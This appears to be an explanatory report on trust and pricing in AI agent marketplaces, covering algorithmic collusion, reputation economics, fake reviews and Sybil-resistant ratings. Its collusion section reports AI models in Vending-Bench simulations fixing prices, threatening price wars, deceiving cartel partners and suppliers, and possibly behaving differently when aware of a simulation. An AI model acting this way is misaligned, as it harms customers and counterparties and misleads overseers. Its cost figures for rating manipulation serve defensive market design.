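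Price bands are hard to apply because most goods aren't standardised. Every E-mini contract for a given month is identical, but a jump from $40 to $400 for a used bicycle might be an error or reflect a better bicycle. Bands can still work for repeat purchases. The coffee importer's agent could refuse to pay more than twice its average price over the past month without anyone else's cooperation.

Cancelling a purchase works for physical goods, which a buyer can return, but not for information, which a buyer can't unlearn. An x402 payment is also hard to reverse without the seller's consent. Spending limits that apply before payment are therefore especially important. They are also the easiest remedy to copy, because each principal can set one without waiting for a central authority. Knight's experience suggests that the limit should stop the purchase automatically instead of alerting someone.

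Ordinary shopping may be unlikely to produce a crash like that of 6 May, which depended on traders who resold within seconds. Few agents buy goods such as bicycles to resell them immediately. Markets for computing time or advertising space might be more vulnerable if agents start to trade these among themselves.

### High prices without an agreement

Feedback can also lead to a stable price that is too high. Suppose two sellers offer the same coffee price data, which costs each of them 7 cents per sale, and split 100 buyers a day evenly. At 10 cents, each earns $1.50 a day. If one drops to 9 cents and takes all the buyers, it earns $2.00 that day. But if its competitor then starts a price war that brings the price down to 7.5 cents, each earns only 25 cents a day, so the seller that cut its price first gains 50 cents once and then loses $1.25 a day compared with staying at 10 cents.

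Fast programs make undercutting even less attractive. If the competitor reacts within an hour, the gain from a price cut shrinks from 50 cents to about 2 cents. Two programs that watch each other's prices can therefore keep those prices high without exchanging messages.

The economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello showed in 2020 that programs in simulated markets can learn to charge more than competitive prices and to punish a competitor that undercuts them. The programs used Q-learning, in which a program tries different prices and keeps a running estimate of how much profit each brings in the long run. But *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that Q-learning often needs a long training period and that competitors may be able to exploit the programs.

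Language models don't need that training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had them set prices in simulated markets with few sellers. The models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. They kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. Harmless-looking changes to the wording of the instructions changed prices substantially, so a regulator who reads a seller's instructions might find nothing wrong. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models that chose how much of several products to sell divided the market among themselves.

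Open markets offer some protection against sellers keeping prices high. If two sellers hold the price of coffee data at 10 cents, a third can list it for 8. The risk is greatest where few sellers can supply the product or where buying agents contact only the first few they find.

### Price agreements in Vending-Bench Arena

When agents can write to one another, some agree on prices outright. The AI safety company Andon Labs tests this in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which several AI models run competing vending machines at the same location for a year. Each model tries to make as much money as possible, and the models can email one another. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel there in early 2026.

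Opus 4.8 colluded on prices less often than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), but in one case it joined an agreement and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened price wars against agents that undercut the agreed price. Opus 4.8 was also defrauded, sending fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run.

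Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs in which only Claude Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, though chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered presenting it as "market stabilization".

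These cartels can be fragile. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a July 2026 run in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed and emailed one another under pseudonyms. All three paid $1.50 for a drink. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then charged $2.14 once the others had agreed, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). Customers in the Arena nearly always choose the cheapest option. If they buy 90 drinks a day, three sellers who split the sales equally at $2.15 each make a profit of $19.50, while one that sells all 90 at $2.14 makes $57.60.

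In the September 2026 tests, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 didn't collude, but all three deceived their suppliers, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 5.5 made up past prices, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments. The Arena part had only four games, so it is too early to conclude that newer models have stopped fixing prices. Earlier models' reasoning showed they often knew they were in a simulation, so they might behave differently with real customers.

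Collusion and fraud harm people in different ways. Unlike a fraudster's victims, a cartel's customers get what the seller promised at the stated price, but they pay more because the sellers have stopped competing. When Sol deceived its fellow cartel members in the July run, its customers saved a cent. Ratings, deposits and escrow can show whether a seller keeps its promises to buyers, but they don't reveal a cartel whose members deliver the drinks they promised.

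An agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal in the United States and the European Union even if nobody lies to a customer, but independently matching a competitor's price usually isn't. A company can search its agent's emails for evidence of an agreement, as Andon Labs did. If programs keep prices high only by watching each other, there are no such emails, and a buyer's best protection is to get a quote from a seller outside the group.

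## Why ratings discipline sellers, and when cheating pays anyway

A bad rating hurts a seller only by reducing its later sales. A good record is valuable because it attracts buyers, and a seller who cheats risks losing it. Whether ratings keep a seller honest depends on how much the record is worth compared with the gain from cheating once.

### The condition for honesty

Suppose a seller makes a profit of *h* on an honest sale and *G* on a sale in which it cheats, and that a cheat gets a bad rating and never sells again. Let *β*, the discount factor, be the value today of a dollar of profit from the next sale. It is less than 1 because the next sale may never come and because people prefer money sooner. The income of a seller who stays honest is then worth

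*h* + *βh* + *β*²*h* + … = *h* / (1 − *β*)

and honesty pays if

*h* / (1 − *β*) ≥ *G*, or equivalently *β* ≥ 1 − *h* / *G*

In the coffee example, a fresh price costs the seller 7 cents to supply and a stale one costs 1 cent. If the seller gets 9 cents for either, *h* is 2 cents and *G* is 8 cents, so it stays honest if *β* is at least 0.75. If each sale has a one-in-ten chance of being the last, *β* is about 0.9 and the seller's record is worth 20 cents, which is more than the 8 cents it would get by cheating.

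The profit margin matters as much as the prospect of future sales. If competition pushes the price down to 7.5 cents, *h* falls to half a cent and *β* must be at least 0.92. At 7 cents, an honest seller earns nothing, so it gives up no profit by losing future sales. Buyers therefore have to pay trusted sellers somewhat more than the goods cost to supply.

### What a good record was worth on eBay

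Buyers on eBay seem to pay such a premium. Comparing the prices of good and bad sellers can't prove it, because sellers with good records may also write better listings or stock better goods. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) avoided this problem by having one dealer sell under several names. The dealer, a co-author of the study, sold vintage postcards and had a net score of more than 2,000 positive ratings. He prepared 200 pairs of similar lots and chose at random which lot in each pair to sell under his own name and which to sell under one of seven new accounts. The packaging, shipping and service were the same.

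The researchers could use 198 of the pairs. The established account sold 63% of its lots and the new ones 56%. Taking unsold lots into account, they estimated that buyers were willing to pay the established account 8.1% more, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot, though the 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to almost 19%. Some of the premium may have come from old customers. People who had previously rated the dealer accounted for 24% of the bidding on the established account's lots, compared with 11% on the new accounts' lots.

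A premium of $1.20 can still be a strong incentive to be honest. If the dealer took $15, sent nothing and came back under a new name, the lower prices would cost him more than $15 within 13 sales, and he normally listed dozens of items a week. The discount probably lasts longer than that, because the new accounts' 5 to 17 positive ratings didn't measurably raise their prices. But if he cheated 50 buyers before the first complaint appeared, he would take $750, and he would have to make more than 600 sales at the lower prices to lose that much.

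In a second experiment, the researchers gave three of the new accounts one or two negative ratings and compared them with clean accounts over 35 pairs of lots. The clean accounts sold 16 lots and the others sold 14. Neither sales nor prices differed significantly. The sample was small, but Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers never saw the negative ratings. At the time, eBay showed only the net score next to a listing, and buyers had to click to see the negative ratings.

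Those buyers missed useful information. Among eBay sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, those with a clean record received a neutral or negative rating on 0.7% of sales, compared with 2.5% for those with one earlier neutral or negative rating.

### After the first bad rating

Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers over time and found that sales grew by 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week after it. A seller with 100 sales a week would grow to 163 after ten weeks at the first rate, or fall to 43 after ten weeks at the second.

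Later negative ratings did much less damage, and they arrived 25% faster than the first. The condition for honesty predicts this, because a seller whose record has already lost much of its value has less reason to protect it. Sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and just before leaving they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. Some may have been cheating before they left. Others may have shipped late because they were ill or tired of the business, and someone reading the ratings couldn't tell that from fraud.

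### Complaints that buyers don't make

In an earlier study that Resnick and colleagues cite, only 1% of ratings of eBay sellers were negative, and about half of buyers left no rating. Sellers also rated buyers at that time, so a buyer who complained risked a bad rating in return. eBay's founder urged users to leave negative ratings when sellers deserved them. One buyer whose purchase went wrong received a cheque for more than the price, with a request not to complain. eBay later stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings.

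Missing complaints weaken the incentive to be honest. If a cheated buyer leaves a bad rating with probability *q*, the seller loses its future income only with that probability, and honesty pays if

*G* − *h* ≤ *q* × *βh* / (1 − *β*)

The right-hand side is the expected penalty, *F*, from the fraud profit condition. For the coffee seller with a *β* of 0.9, cheating brings in an extra 6 cents and puts 18 cents of future profit at risk, so at least one cheated buyer in three must complain to deter it. The seller can't retaliate against a buying agent that has no public rating, but the agent can complain only if it notices that the price was stale.

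### Names that sellers can replace

The example so far assumes that a bad rating ends the seller's business. But if new accounts are free and buyers treat newcomers as well as they treat established sellers, the coffee seller can change its name after each sale and make 8 cents every time instead of 2.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much cooperation can survive in these conditions. In their model, players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. After each round, a fraction *α* of players leaves for good and newcomers replace them. Players can look up each name's history, but they can't tell a real newcomer from a cheat with a new name.

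If names are permanent, players can cooperate almost all the time by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. Players who can change names can easily escape that punishment. Everyone could instead agree to stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats, but then a single mistake or vandal would end cooperation across the whole market.

What does work is to make newcomers pay dues: established players sometimes cheat them, and the newcomers have to put up with it. A cheat who takes a new name must then pay the dues again. If 10% of players leave after each round, established players need to cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings, and the average gain per round falls from 1 to

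1 − *α* / (2 − *α*) ≈ 0.95

If 25% leave, it falls to 0.86. Distrust is therefore more expensive in a market with many newcomers.

An established name must be worth enough more than a new one to stop its owner from cheating and starting again under a new one. The least wasteful way to create that gap is to take something from newcomers and give it to established players. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does substantially better than this in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Restricting newcomers to small trades until they have built a record also deters cheats, but it wastes more, because nobody receives what the newcomers lose.

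New sellers on eBay accepted lower prices. Among traders of Magic cards, a newcomer had to send its card first and hope that the other trader would reciprocate. For the coffee seller, starting again must cost at least (*G* − *h*) / *β*, or 6.7 cents. Buyers could impose that cost by paying a newcomer only about 2.3 cents for its first coffee price, which is close to what a stale price is worth. Even an honest newcomer would then lose 4.7 cents on that sale, because it spends 7 cents on it.

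### Entry fees and one name per person

Friedman and Resnick consider two ways to trust honest newcomers from the start. One is to charge for each new name. A fee is less wasteful than a slow registration process because somebody receives the money. But if the operator shares the fees among current members, some will stay only to collect them. If the operator keeps the fees, people who expect to gain little from the market may not join.

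A single fee also has to deter people who stand to gain very different amounts from cheating. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, a dollar matters a hundred times more to poor players than to wealthy ones. With 10% of players leaving each round, a fee that stops the wealthy from cheating would have to cost a poor player more than 100 units, but a poor player can expect to gain only about 10 from the whole game. Agent markets with a wide range of prices would have a similar problem. A seven-cent fee is enough to discourage fraud in coffee prices but won't stop someone who sells $200 bicycles and never delivers them, while a $200 fee would shut out the coffee seller.

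The other remedy is an identifier that each person can obtain only once per market. People may still trade under ordinary names, but others will distrust those who do, since an honest trader could have obtained the special identifier. Newcomers who have one can be trusted immediately, because they can't return with a second one if they cheat.

The identifier doesn't have to reveal who the person is. Friedman and Resnick use an analogy to explain a cryptographic method called the blind signature. The applicant writes a new name on a sheet of paper, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper and signs the outside with their real name. The issuing office checks that this person has not applied before and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the office's signature onto the sheet. The applicant can then show others the signed name, which the office did not see when it signed. In the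 digital version, the applicant multiplies the new identifier by a random number before sending it and removes that number from the signed reply. An applicant who uses the identifier immediately might still be identified, because the office could match a newly active name with its latest applicant.

Two problems remain. A cheat can persuade other people to apply for identifiers and then use those, although this is harder than opening an account. Someone must also decide how much of the economy one identifier covers. If it covers every online market, a bad record follows a cheat everywhere, but honest people can't keep their activities in different markets separate. Friedman and Resnick give the example of a merchant who sells both sex toys and children's toys. With software agents, the identifier would have to belong to the principal, since one person can run thousands of agents.

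### When a better record makes cheating more tempting

In the calculations so far, every sale was the same size. In practice, good ratings bring in more business, and a seller with more business can steal more. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this for selling agents whose owners can abandon an identity and start again.

Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe the seller's record. One is the level of its rating, *R*, and the other is the length of the record behind it, *L*, with recent activity counting for more. In the numerical version of the model, the business that buyers entrust to the seller in each round is

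*v* = √(*R* × *L*)

A high rating brings a seller little business until the seller has built up a record. With a rating of 0.9, a seller gets 9% of the maximum business at a record length of 0.01 and 90% at a record length of 0.9.

In each round the seller can work honestly, earning a fee on its business and deciding how much to spend on quality, which improves its future rating. Or it can cheat. It then takes a large share of the money it is holding, but loses any deposit, pays a fixed cost to re-enter and starts again with almost no record.

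Gatta and colleagues set the honest fee, *f*, at 6% of the business and the share a cheat can take, *θ*, at 70%. Re-entry costs 0.05, on a scale where the maximum business per round is 1, and a new seller gets business of 0.01. They also derived an exact solution for the case in which ratings barely change from one round to the next. Without a deposit, cheating pays in that case if

*θv* − *k* + *βfv*₀ / (1 − *β*) > *fv* / (1 − *β*)

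where *k* is the re-entry cost and *v*₀ is a new seller's business. The left-hand side is the money taken, less the cost of returning, plus the income from honest work under the new name. The right-hand side is the income from staying honest under the old one.

Suppose the best possible record brings in $1,000 of business per round, and *β* is 0.9. A seller with that record earns $60 a round by staying honest, so its honest future is worth $600. If it cheats, it takes $700, pays $50 to return under a new name, and then earns honest income worth $5.40. That nets $655.40, so cheating is more profitable. A seller with $300 of business per round has an honest future worth $180 and would net only $165.40 by cheating, so it stays honest. Cheating becomes more profitable than honesty once a seller's business exceeds $446 per round.

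The larger seller is more dangerous because every extra dollar of business adds 70 cents to the proceeds of cheating but only 60 cents to the value of honesty. The re-entry cost keeps the small seller honest because it is large relative to that seller's business, but it is a minor expense for the larger seller.

Patience can reverse this. If *β* is 0.95, every dollar of business adds $1.20 to the value of honesty, and a better record strengthens the incentive to protect it. The reversal happens at *β* = 1 − *f* / *θ*, or about 0.914. This is the same condition as for the coffee seller, with 6 cents as the honest profit and 70 cents as the gain from cheating.

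The table gives the exact solution for other values, changed one at a time. Deposits are a share of current business, and each dollar locked up costs the seller 3 cents a round.

| Change from the example | Business above which cheating pays |
|---|---|
| None | $446 |
| Re-entry costs $25 instead of $50 | $196 |
| Re-entry costs $100 | $946 |
| Less patient seller (*β* = 0.89) | $292 |
| More patient seller (*β* = 0.95) | Never pays |
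| Deposit of 5% | $688 |
| Deposit of 10% | Never pays |

If re-entry is free, cheating is profitable for every seller in the example. A deposit of about 8% is enough to stop all of them, even though a cheat can take 70%, because most of the deterrence comes from the value of the record a cheat would lose.

### Records that recover quickly, or never suffer

The exact solution assumes that a cheat who returns stays small. In the full model the record can grow again, at a rate that depends on the weight of each new round. A new seller reaches half the maximum record length after 23 rounds if each new round counts for 10% of the record length, but needs more than 2,200 rounds if it counts for 0.1%. Quick recovery makes re-entry more attractive, but it also gives honest small sellers more growth to look forward to.

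Gatta and colleagues therefore solved the full model by computer on a grid of 300 ratings by 300 record lengths. When each round counted for 0.1%, the line between honest sellers and cheats almost matched the exact solution, and large enough deposits eliminated cheating. As each round's weight rose to 20%, the line moved further from the exact solution, and in some parts of the grid a better record no longer raised the temptation to cheat. Across their main tests, larger deposits and greater patience generally narrowed the range of records at which cheating paid.

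They also compared a cheat who has to start again under a new name with one who keeps its old name. Cheating generally paid for a wider range of records when the seller could keep its name, because in the model such a seller takes only a small cut in its rating and keeps its long history. If one bad round counts for 10%, a rating of 0.9 falls to 0.81, and the seller keeps most of its customers. This is consistent with Friedman and Resnick's point that a cheat can escape punishment by changing its name, since here there is little punishment to escape. A market therefore needs to make proven fraud ruin the old name, which an average over thousands of past ratings does badly, as well as make a new name expensive.

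Deposits make each unit of business less profitable, so even a seller who would never cheat gains less from improving its rating and spends less on quality. This is a reason to keep deposits no larger than deterrence requires. Honest sellers also put in less effort as their rating approaches the maximum, and more as their record grows longer.

### What the prediction depends on

The 6% fee and the 70% that a cheat can take are illustrative, so the dollar thresholds are not estimates of how many real sellers would cheat. Their ratio matters most. If a cheat could take only 50%, the seller with $1,000 of business would make $455.40 by cheating and $600 by staying honest. Buyers can reduce the share a cheat can take by paying in instalments or limiting how much they have outstanding with one seller.

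The buyers in the model send more business to a seller as its record improves, even when the seller is about to run off with their money. Real buyers might learn to be wary of large orders from anonymous sellers, however good the ratings. The model also assumes that the market always detects cheating and that ratings are genuine, but fraudsters can invent them.

eBay's records don't show the danger growing with reputation. In data from one day in February 1999, sellers with 500 or more positive ratings, and at most one neutral or negative one, made 658 sales without receiving a single neutral or negative rating. That is a small sample from a market where the operator can ban sellers and the police can sometimes find them. Gatta and colleagues are concerned with agents whose owners nobody can identify, so eBay's good experience may not carry over.

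### Thin records on x402

Few buyers on x402 return, so ratings there can discipline a seller only if other buyers see them. The same was true on eBay, where most of the postcard dealer's bidders had never rated him before. A shared record therefore matters much more than it would in a market with regular customers.

The future income at stake is also very small. Ling and colleagues found that 624 recipients in the main x402 catalogue had ever received a payment, and half of them had earned less than $3.96 in total. Many sellers seem to disappear. Only 474 of the 910 web hosts listed in the catalogue still responded with a request for payment when the researchers checked. A seller who expects to close soon has a low *β*, and frequent departures increase the loss from distrusting newcomers in Friedman and Resnick's model.

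A small expected income can deter a seller from cheating on small purchases. A seller who expects to earn another $3.96, all of it profit, has no reason to lose its record by cheating on a one-cent coffee price. But it would gain by cheating a buyer who pays $5 in advance. A thousand satisfied customers at one cent each have paid only $10 in total, so a buying agent should look at the value of a seller's past sales as well as their number. Before the agent pays $200 to a seller with such a record, the seller should have something else to lose, such as a deposit.

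## Ratings invented by fake reviewers

Ratings deter cheating only if a good record is hard to get without good service. On Amazon, sellers have bought reviews from people, one purchase at a time. In a public registry of agents, a program can write thousands of reviews for a fraction of a cent each.

### The market for fake reviews on Amazon

Researchers usually have to guess which reviews are fake, but He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, observed sellers buying them. The sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups that anyone could find by searching for "Amazon Review". On an average day in 2020 there were about 23 such groups, each with about 16,000 members and 568 new requests for reviews, although many people belonged to several groups. Between October 2019 and June 2020, research assistants picked posts roughly at random, found the products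 on Amazon and tracked about 1,500 of them.

Sellers sent reviewers keywords instead of a link, since Amazon might have noticed a link. The reviewer used the keywords to find the product and bought it. About ten days later the reviewer posted a five-star review, preferably with photos, and the seller refunded the price through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller added a payment, which averaged $6.24. Because the reviewer had bought the product, Amazon marked the review as a "Verified Purchase".

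The main cost of a fake review is the product. Suppose the product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make. The seller refunds the reviewer $27.37, which includes sales tax and the PayPal fee, and receives $23 from Amazon after an 8% commission. Including the $15 to make the product, the review costs the seller $19.37. A genuine sale earns $8, so the review pays for itself if it brings in 2.4 extra sales. If a better version costs $20 to make and sells for the same price, the review has to bring in 8.1 extra sales. So fake reviews are most profitable for sellers whose goods are cheap to make.

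In the weeks after sellers began recruiting fake reviewers, the average rating in new reviews rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars and the number of reviews per week nearly doubled. Sales rose too, but many sellers also cut prices or advertised more. To separate these effects, *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio) uses a purge in March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. Sellers who had bought reviews just before or during the purge got little benefit from them, so they could serve as a comparison group. The paper estimates that fake reviews improved a product's sales rank by about 16%.

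The evidence suggests that fake reviews are not mainly a way for good sellers to get started, a use some economists have argued could be harmless. Only 17 of the products were in their first week on Amazon when their sellers began recruiting fake reviewers. In the eight weeks after recruitment stopped, average ratings fell from 4.4 to 4.1 stars, and the share of one-star reviews rose, even for new products. Amazon eventually deleted about half of these products' reviews, after more than 100 days on average. Half of the recruitment campaigns lasted six days or less, so sellers could profit long before the deletions.

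Sellers in these groups bought only positive reviews, according to *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024). To post a bad review of a competitor's product, a seller would have to buy it at full price, and any customers the review drove away might go to a third seller. Where a rating doesn't require a purchase, a bad rating of a competitor costs no more than a good rating of one's own product.

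### One owner with many identities

Each fake review on Amazon needed a person in the United States with an account and a history of reviews. An agent needs only a wallet address, and one owner can create as many as it likes, so a seller with ratings from 500 wallets may own all of them and have no real customers. Computer scientists call the use of many fake identities by one party a Sybil attack, after the title of a 2002 paper by John Douceur. Any system that counts identities is vulnerable to this attack if new identities cost almost nothing.

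Ramji and colleagues point out that the problem is easy to solve if a market can change its rules, because deposits, computational puzzles or credentials make each identity harder to obtain. But everyone has to accept the new rules before they trade. ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for agent registries, doesn't require deposits, puzzles or credentials from reviewers.

### The ERC-8004 registries

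The standard describes three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token, which points to a file describing the agent and its services. Owners can transfer these tokens, so a fraudster could buy an agent that already has good ratings. The Reputation Registry records scores from other addresses, with tags that show what each score measures, such as response time. The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, such as repeating the task.

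*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every entry in the first two registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from the registries' launch in early 2026 to 13 May. The Validation Registry was not yet running on any of the three blockchains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
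| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting one rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Most registered agents seem to be placeholders. About 12,000 of the 173,473 had a valid file that declared at least one service, and some of those services may not work. More than half of the agents on Ethereum had no file. The same description of a trading agent appeared on 49,187 agents, nearly all of them on BNB Smart Chain. Registering an agent before it is ready is legitimate, but the number of registrations is a poor measure of the number of sellers. Registrations across blockchains had passed 550,000 by October 2026, according to *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026).

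### How the researchers flagged reviewers

A new wallet usually can't submit a rating until somebody sends it currency to pay the blockchain's fees. For each reviewer, Xiong and colleagues looked up who had sent the first funds, then who had first funded that sender, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funds led back to the same source.

This method can flag honest reviewers. Many users get their first funds from a cryptocurrency exchange, and the researchers describe no step that excludes exchanges' wallets. A company that tests thousands of agents automatically might also fund all its wallets from one account. The method can also miss careful fraudsters, who could fund each wallet from a different source. The flagged shares are therefore best read as shares of suspected fake reviewers.

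The largest groups' behaviour strengthens this suspicion. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common source of funds wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the total, and 73% of the group's ratings were exactly 70. On Base, one operator used a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 then made no further transactions. The flag doesn't cover wallets funded through smart contracts, so it would have missed this group.

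Removing the flagged ratings left 24,822 agents on Base with no rating. Among agents that still had ratings, the typical score fell by 11 points on Ethereum but rose by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. This means some of the flagged reviewers gave lower scores than other reviewers did, which sellers praising themselves would not alone explain.

### One rating against 1,552

The Reputation Registry can return the average of an agent's scores. It accepts scores as large as 10³⁸, positive or negative, so a single entry can move that average anywhere. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, the entry that changes the average to a target *t* is

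*x* = (*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*

The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. The ratings add up to about 155,045, so a single rating of −155,045 would bring the average to zero. Posting it would cost about a quarter of a cent at the typical price on Base. The fake review of the $25 product on Amazon cost about 7,000 times as much.

The obvious fix is to limit scores to between 0 and 100. A fake reviewer would then need 171 ratings of zero, costing 46 cents in total, to pull this agent's average below 90. Most agents have far fewer ratings, so their averages are easier to move. If an agent has four ratings that average 88, one more rating of 100 raises its average to 90.4. Xiong and colleagues found that, among agents scored on a 100-point scale, the median agent on each blockchain needed one rating of 100 to reach 90, and 68% to 88% needed five or fewer.

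The median is harder to manipulate than the average, because an attacker has to supply about half of all the ratings to control it. For the agent with 1,552 ratings, an attacker would need about 1,552 fake ones, which would cost $4.19 on Base. A better formula makes an attack more expensive, but not by enough when each fake rating is so cheap.

Among agents on Base to which the researchers could trace payments, the median had received 70 cents in total, or 259 times the cost of a fake rating. A better score might not bring in any new customers, but a fake rating costs so little that even a slight chance of a small sale would cover it.

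### What the standard's designers intended

The ERC-8004 specification warns that averages over all reviewers are vulnerable to fake identities, and it does not offer them as trust scores. To get an average from the registry, a buying agent has to list the reviewers it wants to include, and it can restrict the result to one tag. If it lists only reviewers it trusts, the average excludes strangers' ratings, such as the one of −155,045. The designers expected other services to do more sophisticated scoring outside the blockchain.

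Xiong and colleagues answer that these defences don't yet work. The services that were supposed to rate the reviewers don't exist. Tags have no agreed scale, so some scores tagged "review" are out of 5 and others are out of 100. Services that calculate scores outside the blockchain still rely on the same ratings, and on each blockchain at least 98.7% of those included neither a proof of payment nor a reference to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of payment that x402 uses, although some of the others may have used free services or paid in another way.

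The designers' reply fairly describes the standard, but it doesn't help a buying agent that knows none of the reviewers, because the agent would have to know which ones to trust before it could choose which to include.

Xiong and colleagues recommend that each rating refer to a real payment or task. This would stop people from rating sellers they never paid, but owners could still pay their own accounts, as many already do on x402. The registry would also have to check the evidence. Of 770 ratings on Base that included a supposed proof of payment, 93% came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings with no evidence.

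### Ratings from a buyer's own connections

A different approach is to give each buyer its own ratings, based on its connections to other participants. Fake reviewers' praise for one another doesn't affect those ratings unless someone the buyer has reason to trust is connected to the reviewers.

This approach descends from EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for peer-to-peer networks, where participants deal directly with one another. EigenTrust starts from a set of participants presumed trustworthy. Anduin, the rating method developed by Ramji and colleagues, instead starts from the sellers that a particular buyer has already paid. It uses only x402's public payment records, so it needs no reviews.

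### Anduin on a small payment graph

Suppose the coffee importer has been buying shipping data and wants to know whether to trust a new seller of coffee price data. A roaster and a café use the same shipping data service, and both have bought from the new seller. The amounts come from an example by Ramji and colleagues.

| Buyer | Paid to the shipping service | Paid to the new seller |
|---|---|---|
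| Importer | $4 | Nothing yet |
| Roaster | $8 | $8 |
| Café | $1 | $1 |

The simplest rating is a shop's number of buyers, and the number to beat is two. A fraudster can beat it with three wallets that each pay the fraudster's own shop. The money comes back to the fraudster, so the attack costs only three transaction fees, or about 5 cents at the average fee of 1.7 cents that the researchers assume.

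The importer could count only buyers who also use the shipping service. Each fake buyer must then also pay the shipping service, but one cent is enough, so three of them cost about 13 cents. Adding up what these shared customers spent at the new seller works even less well, because a single fake buyer can beat the honest total of $9 by paying one cent to the shipping service and $10 to the fraudster's own shop.

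Anduin treats each payment relationship as a pipe whose width is the amount paid. The new seller's rating is the amount that could flow to it from the importer through the shipping service and that service's other customers. The rating has three versions.

- Maximum flow gives the new seller a rating of $4, because the importer's own pipe is $4 wide.
- Summation flow treats each customer separately. The route through the roaster can carry $4 and the route through the café $1, so the rating is $5.
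- Amplified flow multiplies the width of the importer's pipe by the number of customers who have paid both sellers, here two. The pipe is now $8 wide, and the roaster and the café together can carry $9, so the rating is $8.

To get a high rating, a fraudster needs wide pipes from the shipping service to its fake buyers. Each of these pipes is as wide as the amount that buyer has paid the shipping service, and the fraudster doesn't get that money back. The fake buyers can pay the fraudster's own shop any amount, but the pipes to the shop can't carry more than the fake buyers receive from the shipping service. If the fake buyers spend $8 at the shipping service, the shop's rating can't exceed $8, whether there are two fake buyers or a thousand. Ramji and colleagues prove this limit for all three versions. To overtake the honest seller under amplified flow, the fraudster has to spend more than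 $8.

### The test on 813 buyers

To test the ratings, Ramji and colleagues used payments from the 90 days to 21 June 2026 to predict which new seller each buyer would choose next. They checked the predictions against 813 buyers who paid an established seller for the first time in the following 30 days. The methods chose from an average of 381 candidates per buyer. The researchers also calculated how much a fraudster would have to spend to rank its own shop first, or in the top 25, for all 813 buyers.

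| Rating | Buyer's next seller ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total usage | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of shared customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Shared customers' spending | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summation flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Amplified flow predicted buyers' choices almost as well as the number of shared customers did, and taking first place under it cost 23 times as much. Maximum flow predicted poorly because it gives every well-connected seller the same rating, equal to the buyer's own total spending, which produced ties for 78% of buyers.

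Total usage looks like the safest rating only because taking first place would require 12.8 million payments. The researchers assumed a fee of 1.7 cents per payment. One group of linked x402 wallets lost only 0.02 cents per payment, and at that rate first place would cost about $2,800.

The $8,259 comes to about $10 per buyer. A fraudster that stole $200 at a time would recover the full amount from 42 victims, while one that sold stale coffee prices at a cent each would need more than 800,000 sales. The rating therefore protects small purchases much better than large ones. The fraudster can also choose its targets. Taking first place for only the largest buyer, which had spent $12,612, would cost $291 under amplified flow. The real cost could be even lower, because the fraudster receives the services its fake buyers pay for and may be able to use or resell them.

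### Popular sellers, newcomers and cheats

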